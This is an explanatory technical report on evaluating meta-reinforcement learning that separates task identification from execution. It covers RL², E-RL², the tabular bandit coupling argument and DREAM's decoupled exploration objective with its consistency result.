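# Separating task identification from task execution when evaluating meta-reinforcement learning

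## Exploration episodes, scored episodes and what each score can show

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action; the environment then gives it a new state and a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. Interaction is divided into episodes, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, and this can take a very long time. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the leading agents at the time needed nearly forty days of non-stop play to master one Atari game, while a human player needed two hours.

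Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) moves most of that learning to an earlier stage. The agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from the same family within a few episodes. A task is an environment with its own dynamics (how actions change the state) and reward function. The agent normally gets no description of the new task, so it must first identify the task by acting and then perform it.

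*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen, where it has to find the pots, spices and utensils. Such a robot could fail to make a stew because it never finds the pot, or because it finds the pot but burns the stew. A score that records only whether dinner was served cannot distinguish between these failures.

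Finding the pot stands for task identification, which means acting to find out the facts about the current task that good performance depends on. Making the stew stands for task execution, which means performing the task once those facts are available. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) draws a similar distinction with a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. The driver's knowledge of steering and braking carries over from track to track, but the driver has to discover how slippery the current track is while driving.

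In multi-task RL, an agent also trains on many tasks, but it does not need to identify the current one because it receives a correct description of it as an input. Beck and colleagues regard this as generally the easier version of meta-RL. If the same agent can attempt the same task once with the description and once without it, the difference in return gives some idea of what it failed to find out about the task.

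### RL² and E-RL²

Most experiments in this area use RL² or compare something with it. Duan and colleagues built RL² around trials, each of which is a series of episodes on one fixed task. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory. At the start of each trial, the training program draws a task at random and clears the memory. At each step, the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks whether an episode has just ended. It uses these to update its memory and pick the next action. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting state, but the network keeps its memory until the next trial.

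The name RL² refers to two kinds of learning. In the outer loop, an ordinary RL algorithm slowly changes the network's weights over many trials. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed and the agent learns quickly within a single trial by storing what it has seen in memory. The outer loop maximizes the total discounted reward of the whole trial, with no separate reward for exploration. An agent trained this way should therefore explore only to the extent that the information it gains makes up for the reward it gives up before the trial ends.

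The maze experiment in the same paper shows the inner loop adapting to a task. The agent navigated small mazes from camera images, with two episodes per maze and the same layout and target in both. It earned +1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step. In its best training run, successful trips took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, which suggests that the agent remembered something about the target's location. The success rate hardly changed, from 99.3% to 99.6%, so it would not have revealed the improvement on its own. In some mazes, the agent found the target in the first episode but forgot where it was and searched again in the second. A long second trip could therefore come from forgetting or from poor navigation, and Duan and colleagues had to look at individual trajectories to see which.

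*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes E-RL², a variant that sets aside the first few episodes of each trial for exploration. The network still observes the rewards in those episodes, because rewards often reveal what the task is. But when the outer loop computes the return used to adjust the weights, it multiplies each reward by 0 in exploration episodes and by 1 in later ones. An action in an exploration episode therefore earns credit only through its effect on rewards in later episodes. Beck and colleagues note that this makes the training signal sparser, but they expect it to help where immediate and plentiful rewards would otherwise discourage the agent from exploring.

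Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² on Krazy World, a grid of coloured squares where some squares give a reward, some kill the agent, some are ice and some are locked doors. The colours and the rules of movement can change from task to task. Agents of both kinds played three exploratory episodes, then were scored on the fourth and fifth. E-RL² reached the best final score of the algorithms tested. RL² did comparatively badly, and when the researchers inspected its trajectories by hand, they saw it find a single goal square and then stop exploring.

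The paper also tries to measure identification directly, with three counts: the share of square types the agent visited, the number of times it died on a deadly square, and the number of goals it reached. An agent that identifies well should step on the deadly type once and avoid it from then on. The paper presents these counts as heuristics, and they are rough, since the third depends on execution as much as on identification. Even so, they ranked the algorithms differently than the score did. E-MAML, another method from the paper, which adapts by changing the policy's weights, inspected square types most consistently, but E-RL² had the higher final return.

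### Three ways to score a trial

One formula covers the usual scoring conventions. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, a trial has H episodes, and the first K are exploration episodes whose reward does not count. The objective is the expected sum of the returns of the remaining H − K episodes, averaged over tasks. When K = 0, every episode counts and the objective is the cumulative return, which RL² maximizes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes both K = 0 and K > 0 as current practice, and uses a version of RL² as its meta-RL baseline. A third option is to report only the return of the first episode, when the agent has no earlier experience of the task.

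The choice of which episodes to score can reverse a ranking. Suppose two cooks are each given a trial of two evenings. The first cook spends the first evening searching the cupboards and serves nothing, then makes a dinner worth 1 on the second evening. The second cook never searches, and on both evenings makes a sandwich worth 0.6 from what is on the counter. The second cook wins by 0.6 to 0 on the first evening alone, and by 1.2 to 1 on cumulative return. If the first evening is not scored, the first cook wins by 1 to 0.6. The first cook also wins if the trial lasts four evenings and all of them count, by 3 to 2.4.

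A low cumulative return may reflect a decision to search that was sensible, or would have been in a longer trial. Beck and colleagues point out that more exploration generally becomes worthwhile as the scored part of the trial grows, and that a free period allows an agent to take more risks. Giving up reward to explore also lowers the cumulative return, a separate problem that free exploration episodes remove.

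Free exploration episodes don't remove the ambiguity, because there is still only one score afterwards, and a low score can mean that the agent failed to identify the task or that it failed to execute it. The scored episodes can also include exploration. Beck and colleagues illustrate a case in which there are too few free episodes, so the agent keeps exploring during the first scored one and gets a lower score. The labels "exploration" and "exploitation" (the usual word for a later, scored episode) describe how the episodes are scored, and the agent's behaviour may not match them.

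Hoppmann and Scholz complain more broadly that many papers use "performance" to mean only the total loss on test tasks, which often isn't enough to characterize how well an agent adapts. They define several further measures, including how fast the loss falls during adaptation and how it changes on unfamiliar kinds of task. These measures are useful, but each is computed from the same loss, so slow improvement could still come from either slow searching or poor use of what the agent found.

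A decoupled score reports identification and execution separately, and is possible in principle whatever the training method. End-to-end training adjusts exploration and execution together, using the reward that execution earns. RL² and E-RL² both work this way, although E-RL² ignores the early rewards, so its exploration learns only from later success. Decoupled training gives exploration its own objective, mainly to address the coupling problem: exploration earns no credit until execution is competent, and execution cannot become competent without the information that exploration provides. A researcher can train an agent on two objectives but publish a single return, which doesn't distinguish the two abilities, or train it end to end and measure each ability separately.

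### Four quantities and two gaps

A decoupled score needs reference points to compare the agent's return with. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) supplies two of them. Each trial in the paper has one unscored exploration episode of fixed length, then one or more scored episodes. Each training task has a unique ID that the agent can see in training but not at test. In this set-up, it helps to distinguish four quantities, each averaged over the test tasks.

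- **V\*** is the best return that any policy could achieve with the task known. It belongs to the tasks and does not depend on which agent is under test.
- **The informed score** is the return that the trained agent earns when it receives the task as an input and so has nothing to identify.
- **The return after the agent's own exploration** is the ordinary test result, in which the agent explores first and then acts on what it found.
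- **The no-exploration return** is the best return that any policy could achieve without exploring at all. In the kitchen, it is the best dinner one can make from what is already on the counter.

Two subtractions follow:

execution gap = V\* − informed score

identification gap = informed score − return after own exploration

The first gap is what the agent loses even when it knows the task. The second is what it loses in addition because it has to identify the task. Their sum is the total shortfall from V\*. This report uses these names and subtractions to compare results that different papers present in different forms. They are not established measures, and the papers discussed above do not report them under these names.

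The no-exploration return is not used in either subtraction, but it helps interpret the results. The gap between it and V\* is the most that knowing the task can add to the return. If the gap is close to zero, the benchmark cannot test identification, because an agent can get a near-optimal return without exploring. If the gap is large and the agent's ordinary return is at the no-exploration level, the agent has gained nothing from its exploration episode. It may have failed to look in the right places, or it may have looked there and failed to use what it saw. Only a further measurement can distinguish the two.

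### Two agents with the same score

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. A perfect cook who knows the kitchen always succeeds, and no one succeeds without knowing where things are. Agent A identifies half of the tasks and executes those perfectly. Agent B identifies every task but executes successfully only half the time. After an unscored exploration episode, both agents average 0.5.

| Measurement | Agent A | Agent B |
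|---|---|---|
| V\* | 1 | 1 |
| No-exploration return | 0 | 0 |
| Return after own exploration | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Informed score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Execution gap | 0 | 0.5 |
| Identification gap | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score of a perfect executor that uses this agent's exploration | 0.5 | 1 |

The first three rows are the same for both agents, so reporting only those rows would not show what either agent needs to improve. Their informed scores differ. A never fails once it knows the task, so more training in cooking would not help it. B does no better with the task description than without it, so it would not benefit from better exploration.

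The test in the last row leads to the same conclusion, but it keeps each agent's exploration and replaces the part that executes. A perfect executor always succeeds with B's notes but fails on half the tasks with A's, because A's notes do not contain the answer. This test is useful when the experimenter can read the agent's exploration record but cannot easily give the agent a task description. It requires an executor (a program or a person) that knows how to use such a record.

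A trial with several scored episodes can provide some weaker evidence with almost no extra work. If A learns nothing new after exploring and B's failures are random, A will succeed in all of a trial's scored episodes or in none, whereas B will often succeed in some and fail in others. This pattern can mislead if B's failures depend on the task. For example, if each task asks for either a soup or a roast and B can cook only soups, B will also succeed throughout some trials and fail throughout others. Longer exploration is another easy test, since it might raise A's score but cannot raise B's. If the score doesn't change, though, we learn little, because A may have repeated the same incomplete search.

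The subtraction isolates the weakness of A and of B because each has only one. A third agent, C, identifies half of the tasks and executes successfully half the time, and the two kinds of failure are independent. Its ordinary score is 0.25 and its informed score is 0.5, so its execution gap is 0.5 and its identification gap is 0.25. A identifies just as many tasks as C, but its identification gap was 0.5. C's is smaller because C would have failed half of the unidentified tasks even if it had identified them. Poor execution therefore shrinks the identification gap, and an agent that can't execute any task has an identification gap of zero however badly it explores.

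For C, the last test in the table is more informative. A perfect executor would score 0.5 with C's exploration, the same as with A's, which shows the full weakness in identification. The ratio of the ordinary score to the informed score (0.25 divided by 0.5) would also show it, but only because the example makes the failures independent and sets the no-exploration return to zero. When an experiment allows both replacements, reporting both is better than relying on one subtraction.

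### Where the gaps mislead

An identification gap may arise because the exploration episode is too short for any agent to find out what matters, however well it explores. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum of their training method reaches V\* without the task ID at test, but the proof assumes that the exploration episode lasts at least some finite number of steps and that the agent can reach the relevant states from wherever it is. The guarantee doesn't cover shorter episodes.

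The bandit experiments in Duan and colleagues show roughly how large this effect can be. In a bandit problem, a player chooses among levers that each pay out with a fixed, unknown probability. The hardest short version had fifty levers and ten pulls, all of which counted towards the score. The experimenters drew each probability uniformly from between 0 and 1, so the best of the fifty levers pays out about 98% of the time on average, and a player who knew which one it was would expect about 9.8 from ten pulls. RL² earned 6.8, the highest score among the eight strategies compared, several of which were designed by hand for this kind of problem. Random pulling earned 5.1. Pulling a lever takes no skill, so the execution gap is zero and the whole shortfall of 3.0 counts as an identification gap. Probably no player could close most of that gap, because ten pulls can test at most ten of the fifty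 levers.

A fairer ceiling would be the return of an ideal explorer with the same limited time. Such an explorer follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which chooses each action based on what the agent currently believes about the task and takes into account what the action would teach it. Researchers could use this return to split the identification gap into the loss that no agent could avoid and the loss due to the agent being tested. However, Beck and colleagues explain that the policy can be computed exactly only for the simplest problems. V\* can also be hard to obtain in a complex environment. If a researcher replaces it with the return of the highest-scoring informed agent trained so far, the execution gap will be underestimated whenever a higher return was possible.

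The informed score has a different weakness, because many agents have no fair way to receive the task description. RL² has no input for one. If an experimenter added an input after training, the network would not have learned to use it, and a bad result would not measure the agent's skill. The same problem can arise even when the agent was trained with such an input. Beck and colleagues describe a policy trained to walk to a goal somewhere on a circle, with the goal's coordinates as an input. Before any exploration, the agent's best guess about the goal might be the centre of the circle. No training goal lay there, so the policy's response to that guess is undefined.

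The problem is most severe when the task description is an ID, typically a list of zeros with a single one whose position marks the task. The agent can learn what each training task's ID stands for, but a new task gets a new ID, which Liu and colleagues observe is uninformative. Similarly, a cook learns little from hearing that she is in kitchen number 412 if she has never been there. An informed score based on such IDs is therefore only meaningful on training tasks, where part of the success may be memorized. Measuring an informed score on new tasks requires descriptions that still make sense there, such as "the pots are in the left-hand cupboard". The agent must also have trained with descriptions of that kind, as in IMPORT, which trains its policy on both true and inferred task descriptions.

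For an agent such as RL², the experimenter can approximate an informed score indirectly by feeding the network a record of good exploration collected by another agent, then letting it continue from the resulting memory state. This comes close to telling the agent the task in a format it already takes as input, but the result is not quite an informed score. The record may look unlike anything the agent would have produced itself, so a failure might come from poor execution or from difficulty interpreting the record.

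## A one-step bandit where end-to-end training is slow to learn identification

The coupling problem arises early in training, when the agent can neither explore nor execute. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains it using the robot chef, which needs the ingredients to learn to cook but gets no reward for finding them until it can cook. Slides from Stanford's CS224R course (2025) later give this problem as the reason end-to-end training is hard when a task requires exploration.

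Coupling can also make exploration worse than it was at the start. *Explore then Execute* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the decoupling paper, describes an agent that happens to explore well but earns little reward afterwards because it can't yet use what it found. Because the reward is low, training makes that kind of exploration less likely. The agent then collects fewer informative records, so it also learns execution more slowly.

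### One action that reveals the task

Slow learning in a large neural network could have many other causes, so Liu and colleagues built an example small enough to keep every value in a table. Each trial has one exploration episode and one scored episode, each lasting a single step. In the exploration episode, one action reveals the task's ID and the others reveal nothing. In the scored episode, exactly one action earns 1 for each task, and all others earn 0.

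With eight actions and eight equally likely tasks, the agent is like a cook who may open one of eight cupboards before serving one of eight dishes. One cupboard contains a note naming the dish the guest wants, and the other seven are empty. A cook who reads and understands the note always serves the right dish, so V\* is 1. Without the note, the cook can only guess, so the no-exploration return is 1/8. Opening a cupboard carries no penalty, which rules out one common reason for exploring too little.

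### How RL² comes to undervalue the note

Q-learning is an RL algorithm that estimates the expected return after each possible action, called the action's Q-value. In the ε-greedy version, the agent picks at random from all the actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The tabular version of RL² stores two kinds of Q-value. Q_task(τ, a) is the estimated reward for action a in the scored episode, given the exploration record τ. Q_exp(a) is the estimated value of taking action a in the exploration episode. Exploration earns no reward of its own, so the algorithm copies its value from the best estimate for the scored episode that follows:

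Q_exp(a) ← V_task(τ_a) = the largest Q_task(τ_a, a′) over all actions a′

Here τ_a is the record that action a produces. Suppose all estimates start at zero, with |A| = 8 actions and ε = 0.1.

After opening an empty cupboard, the agent has to guess. Each dish is right in one task out of eight, so the agent's value estimates for the dishes in this situation settle at around 1/8. The cupboard's exploration value is set to the largest of these estimates. Early in training, this can be well above 1/8 because the largest estimate belongs to whichever dish has done best by chance.

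After reading the note, the agent uses a separate set of estimates for each task. Each set stays at zero until the agent reads the note in that task and happens to serve the right dish. Once it has done so in k of the eight tasks, the note's value averages about k/8. This value starts at zero, so the note ranks below an empty cupboard in the table. Success in one task raises it only to 1/8, which is what guessing earns. The agent needs successes in at least two tasks before the note looks better than guessing, and possibly more while luck still inflates the other estimates.

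In the meantime, the agent opens the right cupboard only when it happens to pick it at random, which has probability ε/|A| = 0.1/8, or about once in 80 exploration episodes. Even then, the agent doesn't know which dish the note calls for, and a random guess is right one time in eight. The agent therefore reads the note and serves the right dish only about once in 640 trials. It rarely reads the note because it assigns a low value to opening that cupboard, and the value stays low because the agent gets so little practice using the note.

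The cycle breaks once the agent's estimated value for reading the note exceeds its estimates for opening the empty cupboards. The agent then reads the note in about 73 of every 80 exploration episodes and gets regular practice on every task. In Liu and colleagues' curves, both kinds of value rise faster after this point, but RL² needs many samples to reach it.

### Predicting the task instead

DREAM, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, uses decoupled training. In the bandit, it takes the value of exploring from a decoder, a model that predicts the task from the exploration record:

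Q_exp(a) ← log q(μ | τ_a)

Here μ is the true task and q is the probability the decoder assigns to it. To get a task's probability, the tabular decoder divides the number of times the record has occurred in that task by the number of times it has occurred in all tasks.

One reading of the note is enough. A record that names task 3 has occurred only in task 3, so the decoder gives that task a probability of 1, which has a logarithm of 0, the highest possible value. An empty cupboard produces the same record in every task, so after one trial in each of two tasks, the decoder gives each a probability of 1/2, with a logarithm of about −0.69. With more data, the probability approaches 1/8 and the logarithm approaches −2.08.

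The decoder needs fewer samples because its training does not depend on which dish the agent serves. It learns every time the agent reads the note, even if the agent then serves the wrong dish. RL² gets no benefit from reading the note until it has discovered the right dish. DREAM's exploration soon becomes optimal, so the agent reads the note in most trials and execution improves quickly too.

The decoder also gets more information in training, because it needs the task ID as the correct answer in every trial. Tabular RL² gets the ID only when it reads the note. The comparison therefore changes both the objective and the information available in training, and it doesn't measure how much each contributes.

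### The sample-complexity theorem

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues prove how large the difference can be in a longer version of the bandit. Each episode now lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. A single sequence of H actions reveals the task in the exploration episode, and each task rewards a single sequence of H actions in the scored episode. There is one task for every possible sequence, so the set of tasks, M, has |M| = |A|^H members, all equally likely. The effects of actions are deterministic and the state records all previous actions, so the table can treat each sequence as one action.

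The proof also sets ε = 1, which means that the agent acts uniformly at random throughout training. The table still changes, and the theorem concerns the exploration sequence that the table ranks highest. Let T be the number of samples after which the revealing sequence is certain to stay at the top. The expected values of T are:

DREAM: O(|A|^H log |A|^H)

RL²: Ω(|A|^(2H) |M| log |A|^H)

O marks an upper bound and Ω a lower bound, both up to a constant factor. Dividing the lower bound by the upper bound shows that DREAM needs fewer samples by a factor of order |A|^H |M|, which is |A|^(2H) here because |M| = |A|^H in this construction. With eight actions, |A|^(2H) is 64 for one-step episodes and 4,096 for two-step episodes.

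The proof treats both learners as coupon collectors. In the coupon collector problem, someone draws coupons at random until they have at least one of every kind, which takes about n log n draws for n equally likely kinds. DREAM must observe the revealing sequence once and every other sequence in two different tasks, which amounts to roughly 2|A|^H coupons. One task isn't enough because the counting decoder gives a probability of 1 to any record that has occurred in only one task, even an uninformative record. Once DREAM has collected every coupon, no later data can reverse the ranking.

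For each task, RL² needs to collect one coupon, which is a trial in which it explores with the revealing sequence and then executes the sequence that this task rewards. The probability of drawing a particular coupon is 1/|M| for the task, times 1/|A|^H for the exploration, times 1/|A|^H for the execution. Collecting all |M| coupons gives the bound above. If any are missing, there is still a small chance that an uninformative sequence will later rank above the revealing one by luck.

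For one-step episodes with eight actions, direct calculation gives an average wait of about 36 trials for DREAM's conditions and about 1,390 for RL²'s. The ratio is about 40 rather than 64 because the bounds leave out constant factors.

Setting ε = 1 simplifies the proof but also removes the vicious circle described earlier. A fully random agent reads the note in one of every eight exploration episodes on average, however low the value it assigns to reading it. It reads the note and serves the right dish once in 64 trials, compared with once in 640 when ε = 0.1 and an empty cupboard ranks highest. The theorem therefore shows that RL² is slow even without the circle, because it must learn to execute before it can value exploration correctly. For smaller values of ε, Liu and colleagues have no proof, but in their experiments DREAM only became faster and RL² only became slower.

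They also simulated how the number of samples needed to learn optimal exploration grows with the number of actions. They ran this simulation 1,000 times with different random seeds and report that the results support the theorem. The returns with eight actions come from only three runs, which would be weak evidence on their own, but here they illustrate a mechanism that one can check by hand.

### How far the example carries

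Because the example uses a table rather than a neural network, limited capacity and generalization errors can't explain the delay. RL² can represent the best policy here and eventually finds it, since random actions still succeed occasionally. The Stanford AI Lab post says that coupling prevents end-to-end agents from learning, but the bandit supports only the weaker claim that coupling delays learning. The delay can still be prohibitive in practice. With eight actions and three-step episodes, the theorem's factor is already 262,144.

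The result is also specific to ε-greedy Q-learning, and the vicious circle depends on initial values that are too low. Suppose every estimate started at 1, and the agent's first attempt at an action replaced that value with the reward it earned. In the one-step bandit, the note's estimated value would then never fall, because the estimate for the right dish in each task would be 1 whether or not the agent had tried it. The estimates for the empty cupboards would fall as guesses failed, and the note would soon rank highest. This remedy relies on the bandit's small size and deterministic rewards, but it shows that end-to-end training is not slow here under every learning rule.

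The construction is also severe because one action reveals everything and the others reveal nothing. In a real kitchen, a cook might find the salt in the first cupboard and the pans in the second, and could still make something edible with only some of the ingredients. Such partial success would give exploration some credit before execution was complete.

Other experiments confirm that reward alone can teach an agent to explore. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained agents only to maximize reward, with no exploration bonus, in bandits with random payoffs and in gridworlds. The agents still sought information when the environment had recurring structure and they could remember past interactions. Liu and colleagues' bandit meets both conditions, since the same eight tasks recur and the agent remembers its exploration record. The two results are compatible because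 the bandit result concerns how long exploration takes to emerge under one algorithm.

### What the return hides during training

Suppose a researcher stops training early on the one-step bandit and finds that the agent earns 1/8 on average. Agents in three different conditions would all earn this much.

| What the agent has learned | Reads the note? | Average return if given the note | Ordinary return |
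|---|---|---|---|
| Neither identification nor execution | No | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Identification only | Yes | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Execution only | No | 1 | 1/8 |
| Both | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues plot two value curves, which correspond to the middle columns. The exploration values show whether the agent ranks the note highest, and the value of the scored episode after the note shows how well the agent can use it. Early in training, RL² is in the first row. DREAM passes through a state close to the second row, since its exploration becomes optimal before its execution does. At that point, a plot of returns alone would show both agents doing badly, but not that DREAM already explores optimally.

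The average return with the note is an informed score, but subtracting the ordinary return from it would not replace the curves. The difference, the identification gap, is 0 in both of the first two rows, as it is for any agent that can't execute, although only one of these agents reads the note. Telling them apart requires looking at the exploration itself, either at its values or at how often the agent opens the right cupboard.

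RL²'s curves need careful interpretation because its exploration values are copies of its execution values. A low value for the note reflects the agent's current inability to use it, and doesn't mean that the note is hard to find or that the dishes are hard to learn. An experimenter could test execution separately by making the agent read the note in every exploration episode. If the agent then guessed dishes at random, it would find the right dish for all eight tasks in about 174 trials on average, compared with about 1,390 if it also chose cupboards at random.

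## DREAM: separate training objectives for exploring and executing

In the bandit, DREAM rewarded exploration that helped a decoder predict the task's ID. This works there because the ID specifies only which dish to serve. A real kitchen also has a wall colour and ornaments. An agent that had to identify its numbered kitchen might study the ornaments, since they can distinguish kitchens as well as the pots can. The Stanford slides *Exploration & Meta-Exploration* (2025) add that a model trained to predict raw IDs may not generalize well to new tasks.

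The full version of DREAM (Decoupled Reward-free ExplorAtion and Execution in Meta-Reinforcement Learning) therefore compresses the ID into an encoding z, a short list of numbers that should keep only the information needed for execution. It then trains the agent to recover z by exploring.

### The four components

| Component | Input | Output | Training objective | In use on new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
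| Encoder | Task ID, μ | Encoding, z | High return for the executor, with little information in z | No |
| Executor | Current state and z | Action in a scored episode | High return | Yes |
| Decoder | Exploration record, τ | Estimate of z | Small error in the estimate | Yes |
| Explorer | Exploration record so far | Next exploratory action | Information gained about z | Yes |

The executor can also receive an instruction, such as "cook pizza", which may change from one scored episode to the next. The Stanford AI Lab post calls this setting instruction-based meta-RL. Without instructions, an agent may only be able to find out which meal the user wants by cooking it and seeing the reward, so it has to perform the task in order to explore. If the instruction names the meal, the agent only has to learn about the kitchen. It can do that without seeing any rewards, which is why DREAM's full name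 includes "reward-free". Ordinary meta-RL is the special case in which the instruction is always empty.

### Finding out what the executor needs

DREAM trains the encoder and the executor together to

maximize E[return of the executor given z] − λ I(z; μ)

Here E is the average over training tasks and randomness in the encoding and the episode, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. I(z; μ) is the mutual information between the encoding and the task ID, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The encoding should contain the information the executor needs to earn a high return and as little else as possible. This kind of penalty is called an information bottleneck.

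Suppose there are four equally likely kitchens, with pots on the left or the right and walls that are blue or white. If the encoding preserves the whole ID, I(z; μ) is 2 bits, one for the pots and one for the walls. If it records only where the pots are, I(z; μ) is 1 bit. The cook does equally well with either encoding, so the second is better because its penalty is smaller. An encoding with 0 bits would have no penalty, but the cook would have to guess where the pots are and would get less reward on average.

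Mutual information is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so DREAM penalizes an upper bound on it. The encoder turns the ID into a vector f(μ) and adds Gaussian noise with variance ρ² to each coordinate. The bound is then

I(z; μ) ≤ E[‖f(μ)‖²] / 2ρ²

where ‖f(μ)‖ is the length of the vector. The Stanford slides explain why both the noise and the penalty are necessary. Noise blurs small differences between encodings, but a network could get round it by making the vectors very long. The penalty on length prevents this.

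In the four kitchens, the encoder could use (m, 0) for pots on the left and (−m, 0) for pots on the right, each with a squared length of m². To also record the wall colour just as clearly, it would need the four points (±m, ±m), each with a squared length of 2m², which would double the penalty without increasing the return.

### Rewarding each exploratory step

*Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DREAM as solving two problems. The encoder solves the first, which is determining what information the executor needs. The second is creating an objective to recover that information, so DREAM trains the explorer to maximize I(τ; z), the mutual information between the exploration record and the encoding.

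This quantity equals H(z) − H(z | τ), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In other words, it is the uncertainty about z before exploring minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing the second term would require the exact probability of each encoding given each record. The decoder supplies an approximation, q(z | τ), which leads to a variational lower bound:

I(τ; z) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z | τ)]

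Under the bound, the record contains at least as much information about the encoding as the initial uncertainty, H(z), plus the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the correct encoding. The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exact. The explorer and the decoder cannot change H(z), so training adjusts both to increase the log-probability term. The decoder learns to read records more accurately, and the explorer learns to produce records that are easier to decode.

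A single reward at the end of the episode would not show which step was useful. DREAM therefore rewards the explorer at each step t for the resulting improvement in the decoder's prediction:

r_t = E[log q(z | τ up to step t) − log q(z | τ up to step t − 1)] − c

The difference is the information gain of the step. The small penalty c discourages the explorer from taking steps that reveal nothing useful.

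The decoder is also Gaussian. It computes a vector g(τ) as its best estimate and uses the same variance ρ² as the encoder, so log q(z | τ) equals a constant minus ‖z − g(τ)‖² / 2ρ². The constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, and so does the average effect of the noise in z. If the remaining factor of 1/2ρ² is absorbed into the scale of the reward, the result is

r_t = ‖f(μ) − g(τ up to step t − 1)‖² − ‖f(μ) − g(τ up to step t)‖² − c

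The reward is therefore the reduction in the squared distance between the decoder's estimate and the true encoding, minus c.

For example, let the encodings be (2, 0) for pots on the left and (−2, 0) for pots on the right, and let c be 0.01. Before exploring, the decoder's best estimate is the midpoint, (0, 0), at a squared distance of 4 from each encoding. When the explorer opens the left cupboard and finds the pots, the decoder moves its estimate to (1.8, 0). The squared distance to the correct encoding falls to 0.04, so the explorer's reward is 4 − 0.04 − 0.01 = 3.95. If it then studies the wall, the estimate doesn't change and the reward for that step is −0.01.

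When these rewards are summed without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the initial squared distance minus the final one, minus c for every step. The explorer therefore cannot earn extra by making the estimate worse and then correcting it. The Stanford slides contrast this approach with rewarding an agent for learning to predict the environment's dynamics and rewards, which can go wrong when there are many distractions. Such a method might reward the agent for studying the ornaments.

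### One training trial and one test trial

At the start of a training trial, the program draws a task, say kitchen 3, which has its pots on the left. The explorer acts for one episode without seeing the task's ID. The program encodes the ID, compares the decoder's estimate with that encoding after each step, and uses these comparisons to calculate the explorer's rewards. The executor then receives an encoding and tries to cook, earning the task's ordinary reward.

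Training uses the cooking reward to adjust the executor and the encoder, and the error in the estimate to adjust the decoder. The explorer learns only from its information gains, so it is not penalized if the executor burns the dinner after a good search. The program can train all four components simultaneously instead of running the two steps one after the other.

In a test trial, the agent enters a new kitchen. DREAM does not use the encoder here, because the encoder cannot get useful information from a new ID. The explorer looks around, the decoder turns the record of that exploration into an estimate of z, and the executor cooks using that estimate. The networks' weights stay fixed throughout.

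At test time, the executor receives only the decoder's estimates. If it had trained only on the encoder's output, even small errors in an estimate could give it an input unlike any it had seen, and large errors would be worse. When a record is inconclusive, the decoder minimizes its squared error by averaging the encodings of the tasks that are still possible. In the example, this average is (0, 0), which is not the encoding of any kitchen. The policy that walks to a goal on a circle had the same problem when its best guess was the centre.

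*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DREAM's solution, which is to replace the encoder's z with the decoder's estimate in every other training episode. The executor can then learn a sensible response to an uncertain estimate, such as trying the left cupboard and then the right. Early in training, the estimates are nearly useless, but the executor still gets good information in the other half of the episodes.

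The Stanford AI Lab post's claim that DREAM learns exploration and execution independently is slightly too strong, because the explorer's target depends on what the executor can use. Until the executor has learned to do something with the pots, recording their location in z does not raise the return, so the bottleneck tends to remove it. The explorer then gets little reward for finding them. However, the executor can learn from true encodings even if the explorer finds nothing. Because the dependence is mainly that of the explorer on the executor, DREAM avoids the cycle that slows down RL².

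### The consistency result

An agent with a separate exploration objective could collect the wrong information even after perfect training. Proposition 1 in the paper by Liu and colleagues gives conditions under which DREAM avoids this problem. If every task is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can reach any state from any other, and the encoder, executor, decoder and explorer are all optimal for DREAM's objectives, then for each task μ there is a finite length T that makes exploration sufficient. When the exploration episode lasts at least T steps, the executor uses only the decoder's estimate and earns on average V\*(μ), which is V\* for the single task μ.

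The proof can be sketched in three steps:

1. The encoder sees the ID, so it can pass on everything that matters for the return. The best executor therefore earns V\*(μ) from the true encoding. The bottleneck removes only information that the executor does not need.
2. In an ergodic task, a long enough exploration episode can try every action in every state. The resulting record shows how the task works, including any fact that z contains.
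3. The record can depend on z only through the task, so I(τ; z) can never exceed I(z; μ). A complete record reaches this maximum, so an optimal explorer must reach it too, perhaps by a shorter route. The decoder's distribution over encodings then matches the encoder's, and the executor earns the same return with either.

Proposition 1 gives DREAM an advantage over other decoupled methods, some of which can fall arbitrarily far short of the optimum, according to the Stanford slides. It gives DREAM no advantage over end-to-end training, because the best policy is also the optimum for RL².

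The assumptions are strong. Ergodicity excludes irreversible mistakes, such as breaking the only jar of salt while looking for the pots. This is stricter than many tasks require, since an agent may need only a few facts that it can learn safely. The second step also relies on a complete record being enough to identify the task. If rewards are random, as in most bandits, two tasks can produce the same finite record, and the return may only approach V\*(μ) as exploration gets longer.

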